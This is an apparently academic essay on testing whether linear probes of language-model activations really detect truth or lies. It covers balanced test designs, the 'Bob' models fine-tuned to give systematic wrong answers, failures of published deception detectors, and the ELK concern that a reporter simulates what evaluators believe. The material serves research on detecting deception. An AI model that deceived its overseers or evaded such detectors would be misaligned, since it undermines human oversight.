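1. Before training, list the features that might pass for truth. For film reviews these include the length of the review, single words such as "awesome", any opinion in the prompt, and what most people would answer.
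2. Build a test set in which each rival is independent of the right answer, so that the two agree on half the questions.
3. Use only questions on which they agree to decide which end of the probe's direction means "true", as Farquhar and colleagues did in the experiment with the company texts.
4. Score the probe's answers against the right answers and against every rival.
5. Report the conflict cases separately, and report every seed.
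6. Put random probes and a supervised probe through the same test, on held-out questions.

Suppose the right answer and a rival feature agree on 900 of 1,000 questions. The table compares a probe that tracks only the rival feature with a probe that tracks truth but makes random errors on a tenth of the questions.

| Questions | Probe that tracks the rival | Probe that tracks truth with errors |
|---|---|---|
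| All 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| The 900 where truth and rival agree | 100% | 90% |
| The 100 conflict cases | 0% | 90% |
| Balanced set | 50% | 90% |
| Balanced set, scored against the rival | 100% | 50% |

Both probes have the same accuracy on the usual test. On the balanced set, the rival probe scores 50%, as would a probe that had learned nothing. Only their scores on the rival feature's labels distinguish these last two.

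Averages over seeds can mislead in the same way. Suppose that, on the balanced set, 20 of 50 seeds give a truth probe with 100% accuracy and the other 30 give a probe for the rival feature with 50% accuracy. The mean is 70%, which looks like the score of a mediocre truth probe, although no probe scores 70%.

If the supervised probe also fails on the balanced set, the right answer may not be linearly readable at that layer, and the unsupervised probe's failure is little evidence against the unsupervised method.

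Balancing takes many more questions as the list of rival features grows. Five rivals and the right answer have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so 1,000 questions provide about 16 of each. Making each rival separately independent of truth takes fewer questions, but a combination of two rivals, such as their XOR, may still correlate with truth.

### Alice's opinion or a repeated word?

In the experiment where Alice states her opinion of a film, a probe for her opinion gives the same answers as a probe that checks whether "positive" or "negative" appears twice. New test prompts could tell the two probes apart. The following design is a suggestion, not a published experiment.

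One can replace "Alice thinks it is positive" with "Alice loved every minute", and the negative version with "Alice walked out halfway through", and then add either "Her allergy test came back positive" or "Her allergy test came back negative", chosen independently of her opinion. If Alice loved the film and her test was negative, a probe for her opinion outputs "positive", while a probe for repeated words outputs "negative".

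The researcher should apply the probe already trained on the original prompts, because a newly trained probe could find a different feature. If the original probe's output tracks neither the opinion nor the repeated word, the probe may have depended on the exact wording of the original sentence.

The third candidate is how predictable the label word is. If everyone in the prompt always contradicts Alice instead of copying her, the opposite word should be the more likely one, which the researcher can check by comparing the model's probabilities for the two words.

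### Eight lie detectors and three rivals

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight published probes for truth, lies or deception in this way. They had language models answer factual questions, first as a helpful assistant and then as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as an astronomer who thinks the Sun circles the Earth. Most of the probes separated the true answers from the false ones. But every false answer followed a prompt that described a character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore placed the true and false answers after the same character's prompt.

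They also wrote three sets of conflict cases, each with a different rival:

- For likelihood, worked examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer the more likely continuation.
- For a character's belief, the prompt says, for instance, that Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so.
- For compliance, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer comes in square brackets.

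The table shows the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, for four of the eight probes and for a new one, on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
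| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.03 is far from chance: it means that the probe almost always ranks the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient right one. The probe is therefore detecting something consistently, and compliance is the obvious candidate. None of the eight older probes passed all three tests.

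For the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added training questions on which the prompt requires the wrong answer. On these questions, truth conflicts with both compliance and likelihood, so the probe's perfect scores on those two tests are unsurprising. Its score of 0.98 with the same prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained none of the 15 characters.

### Rivals nobody listed

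On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly, but it scored 0.17 when both answers followed the same character's prompt. Another rival feature must explain this score, and von Klinski and colleagues have not identified it.

A balanced design cannot rule out other features that correlate with truth. Adding "Shed" or "Banana" at random makes the word independent of truth, but any feature that correlated with truth before still does. In COPA, for example, the less plausible ending would still tend to be the more unpleasant one. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed in practice, since people most want unsupervised methods where they have no labels to check the answers.

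Researchers can still look for rival features they haven't listed by reading the examples with the most extreme scores, as Schouten and Bloem did with COPA, or by checking the eigenvalues. Testing on data from a different source can also break a correlation that nobody noticed. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) prioritizes this kind of transfer over accuracy on familiar data, citing the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found with negation. But this test reveals a rival feature only if the new data separate it from truth.

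One can also trace the probe's output back through the model. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) did this for a probe that detects toxic text in Gemma-2-2B. Two features from the earliest layer dominated the probe's signal. Each was present in about half the prompts, and both responded to derogatory language. A researcher who had assumed that the probe responded to whole sentences would then know to test it on polite insults and quoted slurs.

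### Models trained to give wrong answers for Bob

Nobody knows for certain which features most language models contain besides truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made models with a known one. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 models. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a particular systematic error when it contains "Bob". On sums, for instance, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high, so it labels 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false.

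Every question therefore has a right answer and Bob's answer, and the researchers know both. In prompts with Alice, the right answer is also the model's output, so a probe trained on those prompts could learn either. In prompts with Bob, the model's output can differ from the right answer. Mallen and colleagues scored some of their probes only on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. On these questions, an AUROC of 1 means the probe follows the right answer, and 0 means it follows Bob's.

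For the main comparison they measured how much of a gap each probe closes:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a supervised probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on the right answers in prompts with Alice. The hardest test trains the probe on Alice's easiest questions and measures whether it gives the right answers to Bob's hardest. In that test the floor is 0.53 and the ceiling is 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way from floor to ceiling.

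| Method | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones | All questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% | – |
| CCS | 66% | 54% | 15% |
| PCA | 66% | 54% | 36% |

The last column is the most damaging for CCS, which did far worse when it trained on every question, including Bob's. Being able to use all the questions was supposed to be an advantage of training without labels. On Alice's questions, the right answer and the character's answer are one feature. Adding Bob's questions splits them into two, and CCS may find the wrong one.

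CCS and PCA probes that worked well on Alice's questions usually worked on Bob's too, and they rarely switched to following the model's output. Supervised probes were less predictable and sometimes followed the output in later layers. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe gets at least 95% of the way from chance to its best score.

A probe's failure is also easier to interpret in these models than usual. A supervised probe trained on the right answers recovered them from the last layer almost as well in prompts with Bob (0.862) as in prompts with Alice (0.867). So if another probe misses the right answers, it does so even though the model's activations contain that information.

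Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that the models are somewhat artificial. Light fine-tuning taught them Bob's errors after they had already learned the facts, which may leave the right answer more intact than in a model that learned to mislead in some other way. The gap measure is also unreliable when the floor and ceiling are nearly equal. On a dataset about who wrote which books, both round to 0.64, and the share of the gap closed by CCS comes out as −1,459%.

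### Control tasks

A control task tests whether a probe has memorised its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used the same label wherever that word appeared. The language model cannot have represented these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

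| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but it could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe on the second layer was less accurate than one on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), probably because the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer.

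*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control task does not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best solution is to memorise each word's label. Selectivity therefore compares two different kinds of task, and it is hard to say how large it should be.

Random labels also can't expose a rival that generalises. A probe for Alice's opinion predicts her opinion on new reviews and fails on random labels, just as a truth probe would. A more targeted control shuffles the labels only among examples with the same value of the rival. In the earlier example, where truth and the rival agree on 90% of questions, the shuffled labels still agree with the rival on 90%. A probe that uses only the rival therefore scores 90% on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity is zero.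 A probe that reads truth perfectly scores 100% on the real labels, but one trained on the shuffled labels can't do better than about 90% on new questions.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will lead to a correct answer when patched into the model. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they use information other than position.

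### Changing the activation

So far, every test has asked what information a probe reads. Changing the activation along the probe's direction tests whether the model uses what is there. Let w be the probe's weights scaled to length one, and let μ be the mean activation. Removal replaces an activation φ with

φ − [w·(φ − μ)]w

which sets its position along w to the average. Mallen and colleagues doubled the subtracted part, which reflects the activation to the other side of the average. A swap instead gives the activation the position that another text has along w. For example, if the average is 0, this text is at 3 and another is at −2, removal moves the activation to 0, reflection to −3 and a swap to −2.

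Mallen and colleagues found that reflecting activations along the direction between the mean activations of true and false examples changed the models' answers much more than reflecting them along the directions from logistic regression. Reflection in early layers produced random answers with every probe, probably because it moved the activations outside their normal range. A swap reduces this risk because it uses only positions along the direction that real texts produce.

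In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined the truth probe of Bürger and colleagues on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They ranked the directions once by how closely they align with the probe, and once by how much a small change in them affects the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 directions were in the top 200 of both rankings.

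Removing directions that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing directions that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. When the researchers chose the directions on half the statements and removed them on the other half, the gap between the first two groups shrank to 12% against 9%. Much of what the probe reads therefore has little effect on the answer, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

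### When the best predictor changes nothing

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) explains how a probe can predict a feature very accurately from directions the model ignores. Its probes predict a number, such as a year of birth. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights with the smallest squared prediction error. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, to keep the weights small.

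Centre the activations and the target at zero, and describe each activation by its coordinates along the principal components. These coordinates are uncorrelated, so each weight can be worked out separately. For a component with coordinate zⱼ and target fⱼ on example j, the weight w should minimise

Σ(wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Σzⱼfⱼ / (Σzⱼ² + λ). Dividing the top and bottom by the number of examples n turns this into

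w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance of the coordinate with the target and σ² is the variance of the coordinate. Least squares is the case λ = 0.

Dividing by a small variance can give a large least-squares weight to a component unrelated to the target. In a sample of size n, such a component still has some covariance with the target, typically about σσ_f/√n, where σ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Dividing by the component's variance, σ², gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks.

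Take n = 8,000 and σ_f = 1. A useful component with σ = 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target has a least-squares weight of 0.25. A useless one with σ = 0.01 has a weight of about 1.1, more than four times as large. With λ = 10,000, the useful weight falls only to 0.19, while the useless one falls to about 0.0001. (The numbers are an illustration and not from the paper.)

To test this, Emneby and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B the names of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999, each followed by "was born in 19". They took the 4,096-dimensional activation at the last token of each name in layer 8 and trained probes on it to predict the year of birth, scaled to have variance one. They also computed the mean decade, from 0 to 9, under the model's probabilities for the next digit.

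They then took a pair of people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and replaced the position of the first person's activation along the probe's direction with that of the second person's. If the model uses that direction for the year of birth, the model's expected decade should move towards the 1980s. The swap error is the mean squared difference between the expected decade after this swap and the second person's actual decade. For comparison, they trained a direction by gradient descent to minimize this error.

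| Direction | Prediction error | Swap error | Variance along it | Angle to the direction trained on swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The least-squares probe predicted best, but swapping along its direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as leaving the activation alone. The ridge probe roughly halved the error. With an error of 7.1, the model still typically missed the intended decade by 2.7 decades, so neither of the better directions fully controls the year.

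Emneby and colleagues fitted and tested all of these directions on the same 8,000 people, which makes the least-squares probe look more accurate than it is. In a separate check, they trained on 80% of the people and tested on the rest. The prediction error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 for least squares but only from 0.27 to 0.28 for ridge, so the least-squares probe was also the worse predictor on new people.

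Ordinary overfitting accounts for these numbers almost exactly, although the paper does not include the following calculation. If the best possible linear probe has error s², a probe with d weights fitted by least squares to n examples has an error of about s²(1 − d/n) on its training data and s²/(1 − d/n) on new data. With d = 4,096 and n = 6,400, a training error of 0.05 implies s² ≈ 0.14 and an error of 0.39 on new people, compared with the reported 0.38. With all 8,000 people, the formula gives a training error of 0.068, compared with the reported 0.067.

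Testing on new data would therefore have exposed the bad probe here, but such a test doesn't always expose a bad probe. Emneby and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process. The least-squares probe predicted about eleven times better than the ridge probe on held-out sequences, but moving activations along the least-squares probe's directions had almost no effect.

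The choice of λ matters, but it can't be made by minimising prediction error on the training data, because that error only rises with λ. Emneby and colleagues tried about a dozen values and kept the one with the lowest swap error. They chose it on the same people they tested it on, but picking one of a dozen values is unlikely to explain a drop in swap error from 13.7 to 7.1. A strong feature does not always get a large weight under ridge. The chosen probe largely ignored the largest principal component, which had a variance of 25,570. As λ grows, each component's weight becomes proportional to its covariance with the target, so a strong component unrelated to the year gets a weight near zero.

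This analysis covers probes for continuous quantities and only one large language model. It doesn't directly apply to CCS or logistic regression, though Schouten and Bloem found that CCS similarly tends toward low-variance directions when trained on its consistency term alone.

### A feature the model uses may not be truth

A swap can fail even when the probe reads the right feature. Suppose one coordinate is the feature plus noise and another is the same noise alone. The probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the noise and reads the feature exactly, but the feature affects only the first coordinate. A swap along (1, −1) also changes the second coordinate, so the model may respond weakly.

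A successful swap doesn't prove that the feature is truth either. If a prompt says that everyone copies Alice, a model may well use her opinion to choose its answer, and swapping her opinion would then change that answer.

Tiwari and colleagues, for example, prompted a model to answer falsely and removed the 16 directions that mattered to both the probe and the model. On 800 statements, this changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the model became no more accurate. They explain that the removal takes away evidence for "True". But removing a feature that means "the next word is True" would have the same effect.

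Reversing the question would help to distinguish a direction that represents truth from one that only promotes the word "Yes". One can ask the model in one prompt whether a statement is true and in another whether it is false. If the swapped direction represents truth, moving a false statement towards "true" should make "Yes" more likely in the first prompt and less likely in the second. If the direction only promotes "Yes", it should make "Yes" more likely in both. This test would not distinguish truth from features such as "most people believe it", which would produce the same reversal.

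Truth may also have little influence on a model's answer in the cases where people want to detect it. In prompts with Bob, Mallen and colleagues' models still represented the right answer, but they had learned to output Bob's. A swap test on those prompts could favour the direction for Bob's answer over the direction for the right one.

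## What can general arguments about inductive bias establish?

Tests like these show which feature one probe has found in one model, but they need questions that people can already answer, and Burns and colleagues meant CCS for questions that people cannot answer. To trust a probe on those questions, we need a general argument that training will produce a probe that finds truth. The table gives four such arguments.

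| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | A model represents few features that behave like truth. A search can list them, and simple tests can tell them apart. | Researchers can pick out the feature for what the model itself takes to be true. |
| Usefulness | Models learn features that help them predict text. Knowing whether the text so far is true helps. Useful features take a simple form. | Truth is easy to find in the activations. |
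| Simplicity | Training favours compact solutions. One record of reality with small deviations is more compact than a separate record for each speaker. | The model has one record of reality, and reading it is simpler than imitating somebody's answers. |
| Optimiser | Gradient descent prefers certain solutions among those that fit. In these, each concept lies along a single direction. | A linear probe can find truth. |

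A probe learns from a model that has already been trained. An argument about the model's training may therefore show that the model represents truth without showing that the probe will find it. To predict what the probe finds, the argument has to show why it would find truth rather than other features, such as sentiment or formatting, and why this would still hold when the prompt changes or the model is larger.

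### Scarcity: can one list the candidates?

Burns (2022) argues in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* that a model reading a question and an answer may benefit from representing whether the answer is true and whether a person would think so. It would rarely benefit from representing whether Bill Gates in particular would think so, unless the prompt asked. One could therefore run a method like CCS repeatedly, each time looking for a feature uncorrelated with those already found, until the list is complete. Burns imagines that one to three bits of information would then be enough to choose among the two to eight candidates. He thinks that even needing ten bits, for 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.

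He also suggests choosing between features without labels by comparing their probabilities on questions that only a superhuman model can answer. A feature for "what a human would say" should give a probability near 0.5 on these questions, while a feature for the model's own view should give a probability near 0 or 1.

This argument requires only that truth be somewhere on the list, so it doesn't need an inductive bias towards truth. Burns in fact thinks that CCS alone may well find "what a human would say" in a future model, and he calls this a likely problem by default.

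In *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, Huben (2022) doubts that the list would be short. Language models are good at role-play, so a future model might represent what a superhuman anarcho-syndicalist would say, what a superhuman liberal would say, and hundreds of other views. These views would disagree in overlapping ways, and the majority might be wrong.

Hundreds of views don't refute Burns's argument, because telling 500 candidates apart takes only nine bits, and Burns would accept ten. It matters more whether the search finds every candidate and whether any test can pick the right one. Burns's test separates the model's view from an ordinary person's, but not from those of Huben's characters, who would be as confident on hard questions as the model is.

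Farquhar and colleagues also expect a long list, made up of other people's beliefs. But Burns was counting the views a model consistently works out across questions, whereas his critics count the views it can work out. A model that can imitate a thousand people need not compute a thousand opinions of one film review, and neither side has counted how many it does compute.

A prompt can certainly add to the truth-like features a probe could find. Burns's exception for Bill Gates allows for this, and on Chinchilla a single mention of Alice's opinion was enough. Scale may add features too. Burns guesses that the models of 2022 had only one truth-like feature, roughly "what a human would say is true", and that a superhuman model might also have one for what the model itself takes to be true. If he is right, the early models did not have both features, so CCS's accuracy on them is weak evidence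 of its accuracy on models that do.

### Reporting what is true and simulating what a person would believe

The diamond example of Christiano and colleagues shows how hard that choice could be. They suppose that the prediction model and the person watching the camera both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which. The model's network might have a variable for what is at each position in space, while the person's has a single variable for where the diamond is.

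The direct translator searches the positions for the diamond and sets the person's variable accordingly. If the model's inferred positions put the diamond in a robber's pack, the answer is "in the robber's pack", whatever the camera shows. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions, and computes what the person would infer from them.

Burns's confidence test would fail here. The camera shows a diamond on its stand, so the person is sure that the diamond is safe, and the human simulator gives an equally confident answer. The test works when people realize they don't know the answer, but not when something has misled them.

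Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state this worry as a theorem about training by feedback. In their example, an AI system reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining. The developers cannot observe sunshine, so the reward cannot depend on it directly. An agent is "robustly capable" if it earns the highest expected reward under every possible change to the environment, such as a wind gauge that jams at zero. According to the theorem, any training strategy that does not favor some robustly capable agents over others may produce one that simulates the evaluation instead of reporting its beliefs, even if every evaluation during training was correct.

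The theorem rules out certainty, but it gives no probability that training will select the simulator. It also covers only strategies that depend on the agent's behaviour. CCS uses activations and no feedback, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

### Usefulness: does truth help a model predict text?

Networks reliably learn features that help with their task. Image classifiers learn to detect edges, and language models learn to track sentiment. Burns expects the same of truth, because a text that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate. He extends this to superhuman models with a thought experiment. Suppose a prompt contains many very hard questions, each followed by the right answer. A model able to answer the next question should predict the right answer, and to do so it would have to represent that the earlier answers were right.

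Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, develop the idea into a theory of how language models come to represent truth along a direction. Their premise, the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. They built an artificial language in which every text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. One could read such a text as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random.

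A model that notices a wrong first attribute should be less sure of the second. If there are many possible attributes, noticing this saves

H(ρ) = −ρ·log₂ρ − (1 − ρ)·log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on the last token. The saving is a full bit when half the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Even when 99% of the training texts were true, a transformer with one layer of attention learned to separate true texts from false ones. It memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches of training, and the linear separation appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. The separation never appeared when every training text was true.

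The mechanism depends on the length of a vector. After training, a subject and its correct attribute contribute nearly opposite vectors, so they largely cancel, whereas a false pair leaves a longer remainder. A linear classifier cannot yet separate true pairs from false ones, because the remainders point in all directions. The network then rescales the whole vector to a fixed length, which enlarges the rest of the vector more after a true pair than after a false one. This makes the model more confident about the next attribute after a true pair, and it also lets a linear probe tell the two kinds of pair apart.

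Ravfogel and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in Llama-3-8B. The model assigned the correct next word a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the activations in layer 11 from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones tended to raise the probability again. This fits the theory, but Ravfogel and colleagues do not claim that Llama uses the same mechanism, and they think other mechanisms can probably produce a truth direction too.

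The main problem with applying this theory to a truth probe is its definition of "true". An attribute is correct in this theory if it is the one that usually follows the subject in the training data. If most texts repeat a misconception, the feature would mark the misconception as true. So the theory explains a direction that tracks what people usually write at least as well as one that tracks what is true.

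The evidence for co-occurrence in real text is also weak. Ravfogel and colleagues used a corpus of 2,913 news articles with a label for each event mentioned, and counted 2.09% of the mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from one article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance, but false mentions are so rare that this helps little with prediction. By a calculation not in their paper, learning whether one mention is false reduces the uncertainty about another by about 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.15 bits if false mentions clustered perfectly at the same rate. An article has about 25 labelled mentions, so these reductions add up, but each is very small. Labels of this type also record how a text presents an event, so a mention can count as "certainly false" because the article states, perhaps correctly, that something did not happen.

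The argument also gives no reason to rank truth above other features. Sentiment, topic and the writer's politics also persist through a document, and they save bits in the same way. Someone could measure how many bits each feature saves, but truth might not save the most. Even with that measurement, no theorem connects the number of bits a feature saves to its variance in the activations, which is what CCS and PCA respond to. Burns expects future models to represent truth much as current ones represent sentiment. That comparison also gives a reason for doubt, because sentiment seems to have displaced the right answer on COPA.

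Burns acknowledges that the step to superhuman models is uncertain. A model might contain knowledge that it never connects to language, as a Go-playing system does. A commenter on his essay was unsure why a model would represent claims in a simple way once its knowledge went beyond what people understand. Burns put the probability of his hypothesis at 75% to 80%, but most of that came from the qualification that researchers could easily make the hypothesis true by changing the model or its prompt. He was therefore much less confident that it would hold for an unmodified model.

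### Simplicity: one world or many?

A defender of the simplicity argument, which came up earlier in the example of the children and the missing cookies, adds that even fantasy departs from reality in only a few respects. Water stays wet and fire usually burns. Without this common ground, a reader would have to learn each story's world from scratch.

A model could store speakers' views in fewer entries by recording the truth only once. Suppose 100 speakers have views on 1,000 questions, and each is wrong on 20 of them. Recording each speaker's views separately takes 100,000 entries. One record of the true answers plus a list of each speaker's errors takes 1,000 + 100 × 20 = 3,000.

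However, the true record does not always need the fewest corrections. If 70 of the 100 speakers share a misconception, storing the truth requires 70 corrections on that question, while storing the misconception requires only 30. By this count, the most compact record is the majority opinion, which differs from the truth exactly where most people are wrong. The defender can reply that a model predicts the rest of a story better if it tracks what is really in the kitchen. This is a good reply for events that a text goes on to describe, but a weaker one for misconceptions that never have consequences in the text, such as most of those in TruthfulQA.

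Even if the model has a single record of reality, the argument still needs a reason why a probe would read that record and not somebody's opinion. The commenter on Burns's essay argues that if truth lies along a direction, answering honestly is far simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies that Christiano and colleagues describe. This is partly right for a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations and so cannot work out from scratch what a person would conclude from a video.

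But computing what a person would say helps a model predict human text. Once the model has computed this, a linear probe can read it along a single direction too. Requiring the probe to be linear therefore rules out only features that the probe would have to compute itself. The commenter expected stricter consistency checks to rule out most other candidates. They would rule out crude ones, but a person's opinions can be about as consistent as the truth, so the checks may not exclude a probe that reads those opinions.

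When reporters are more powerful than linear probes, a preference for simplicity can favour the wrong one. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. One proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the state of the prediction model. The counterexample is a reporter that uses that state as a source of random numbers to pick a possible world that fits what the person can see. Its answers vary with the state, but it is still simpler than the direct translator.

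Scale probably makes this worse. A more capable model may represent the world using concepts less like a person's, which makes the translation longer, while a person's reasoning stays as simple as before.

### The optimiser: why do concepts become directions?

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, argue that gradient descent itself favours linear representations of concepts. In their model of language, each word stands for a combination of yes-or-no concepts. "King" and "queen", for example, differ only in gender. The text so far determines the values of some concepts, and the next word reveals the values of all of them. A language model learns one vector for each context and one for each possible next word, and it gives a word a higher probability when the dot product of the two vectors is larger.

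Let v be the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen". Let w₁ be the vector of a context that calls for a male word, and w₀ that of a context that calls for a female one. "Queen" should be very improbable in the first context and "king" in the second, so training has to make

e^(−w₁·v) + e^(w₀·v)

small. If the context vectors stay fixed, this is a linear classification problem like the one that Soudry and colleagues analysed, and v turns towards the direction with the largest margin. "Man" minus "woman" faces the same problem and therefore converges to the same direction. Gender ends up as a single direction for all such pairs of words.

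In simulations with three to seven concepts, Jiang and colleagues found that the average cosine between difference vectors for the same concept was about 0.97 or more. They found roughly the same pattern with Adam, so it does not depend on plain gradient descent. Different concepts were also nearly at right angles, which lends some support to the right angles in the two-feature model.

The theorems cover a simplified part of next-word prediction. They assume that the next word reveals the value of every concept. This assumption works for gender but fits truth badly, because the word that follows "Paris is the capital of France" rarely reveals whether the sentence was true. The theorems also concern the vectors that a model uses to choose its output, whereas people mostly attach probes to earlier layers.

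Even if the result held for truth, it would hold equally for every other concept. The same process would also give sentiment and Alice's opinion their own directions. The argument therefore supports the claim that a linear probe can express truth, but it equally supports the same claim about these other concepts.

Gradient descent also trains the probe, and there the two-feature model does rank features by strength, regardless of what they mean, because the probe learns the stronger feature more often. To conclude that the probe favors truth, one would have to show that models represent truth more strongly than anything else that reverses between the two copies. Jiang and colleagues do not address the relative strength of concepts, and the experiments with planted features show that changing the prompt can reverse which feature is stronger.

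### The sceptics need a ranking too

The arguments so far don't show that a probe will find a rival feature instead of truth. Suppose a model has 1,000 consistent features, each along its own axis. If truth has a variance of 4 and every other feature has a variance of 1, PCA on the differences finds truth every time. The number of rivals doesn't matter as long as each has a lower variance than truth. Farquhar and colleagues allow that the most prominent feature could be knowledge. Huben grants that latent knowledge may have a "stronger signal" than the other views and asks for an experiment to check.

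The claim that models represent many speakers' beliefs also relies on the usefulness argument, so it has the same gap. Representing those beliefs could be useful to a model without the representation being salient. After the failed search for political beliefs, most of the Google researchers who ran it still put 90% to 95% on their hypothesis, and one put 75%. They had reasons to discount a messy experiment, but their confidence fell too little for the hypothesis to have implied a sharp prediction about the result.

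Five of the six researchers also polled themselves. They put over 95% on CCS being unlikely to directly help in carrying out strategies for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and about 70% on the same being true of the wider class of unsupervised methods based on consistency. These are opinions, though they come from people who had spent a long time trying to build a deception detector with CCS. They are about usefulness and don't estimate how often a probe will find something other than truth, since a probe that found truth on four models out of five might still be too unreliable to use.

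The same researchers think the burden of proof lies with anyone who expects linear probes to find knowledge. That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to rely on a probe, but it doesn't show that linear probes will fail to find knowledge. The researchers find it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of the characters it simulates. A method that exploited this difference could avoid their objection, but they tried to think of one and failed.

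### What would make such an argument predictive?

In a later review of the CCS paper, posted under Burns's essay, the reviewer accepts that some truth-like feature is salient on many simple datasets but doubts that language models have an actual truth vector. The reviewer concludes that only experiments can show how closely the models' directions match the truth. Researchers could still use an argument about inductive bias to guide those experiments if it gave them a quantity to measure and a prediction of what should follow from it.

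Variance is the obvious candidate for predicting which feature a probe will find. To test it, a researcher could take a new model and a prompt with a known rival to truth, and measure how strongly each feature shows in the differences within contrast pairs. Before training any probes, the researcher would write down the layer, the list of rivals and the predicted result. If the rival is twice as strong as truth, the two-feature model predicts that about 15 of 50 probes trained from different seeds will find truth, give or take three. If the early stage of CCS is almost the same as PCA, hardly any will. Fifty probes are enough to decide between these predictions, and a count of 35 would refute both.

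A success would confirm that probes follow variance, but it wouldn't explain why one feature has more variance than another. Researchers could study that with the artificial language of Ravfogel and colleagues, whose texts currently have one hidden property, whether their attributes are correct. They could add a second, such as formal or casual style, and vary how reliably each property persists from the first half of a text to the second. If the property that reduces prediction loss by more bits also gains more variance, in models of several sizes, the usefulness argument would start to provide a ranking of features. The next step would be to predict the ranking in language models that weren't used to find the rule.

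Such a rule would also have to predict better than the guess that a new model will behave like the last one. That guess has failed once, since T5-FLAN-XXL needed several mentions of Alice's opinion where T5-11B had needed only one. None of the four arguments can now predict how many mentions a model will need before anyone has trained a probe on it.
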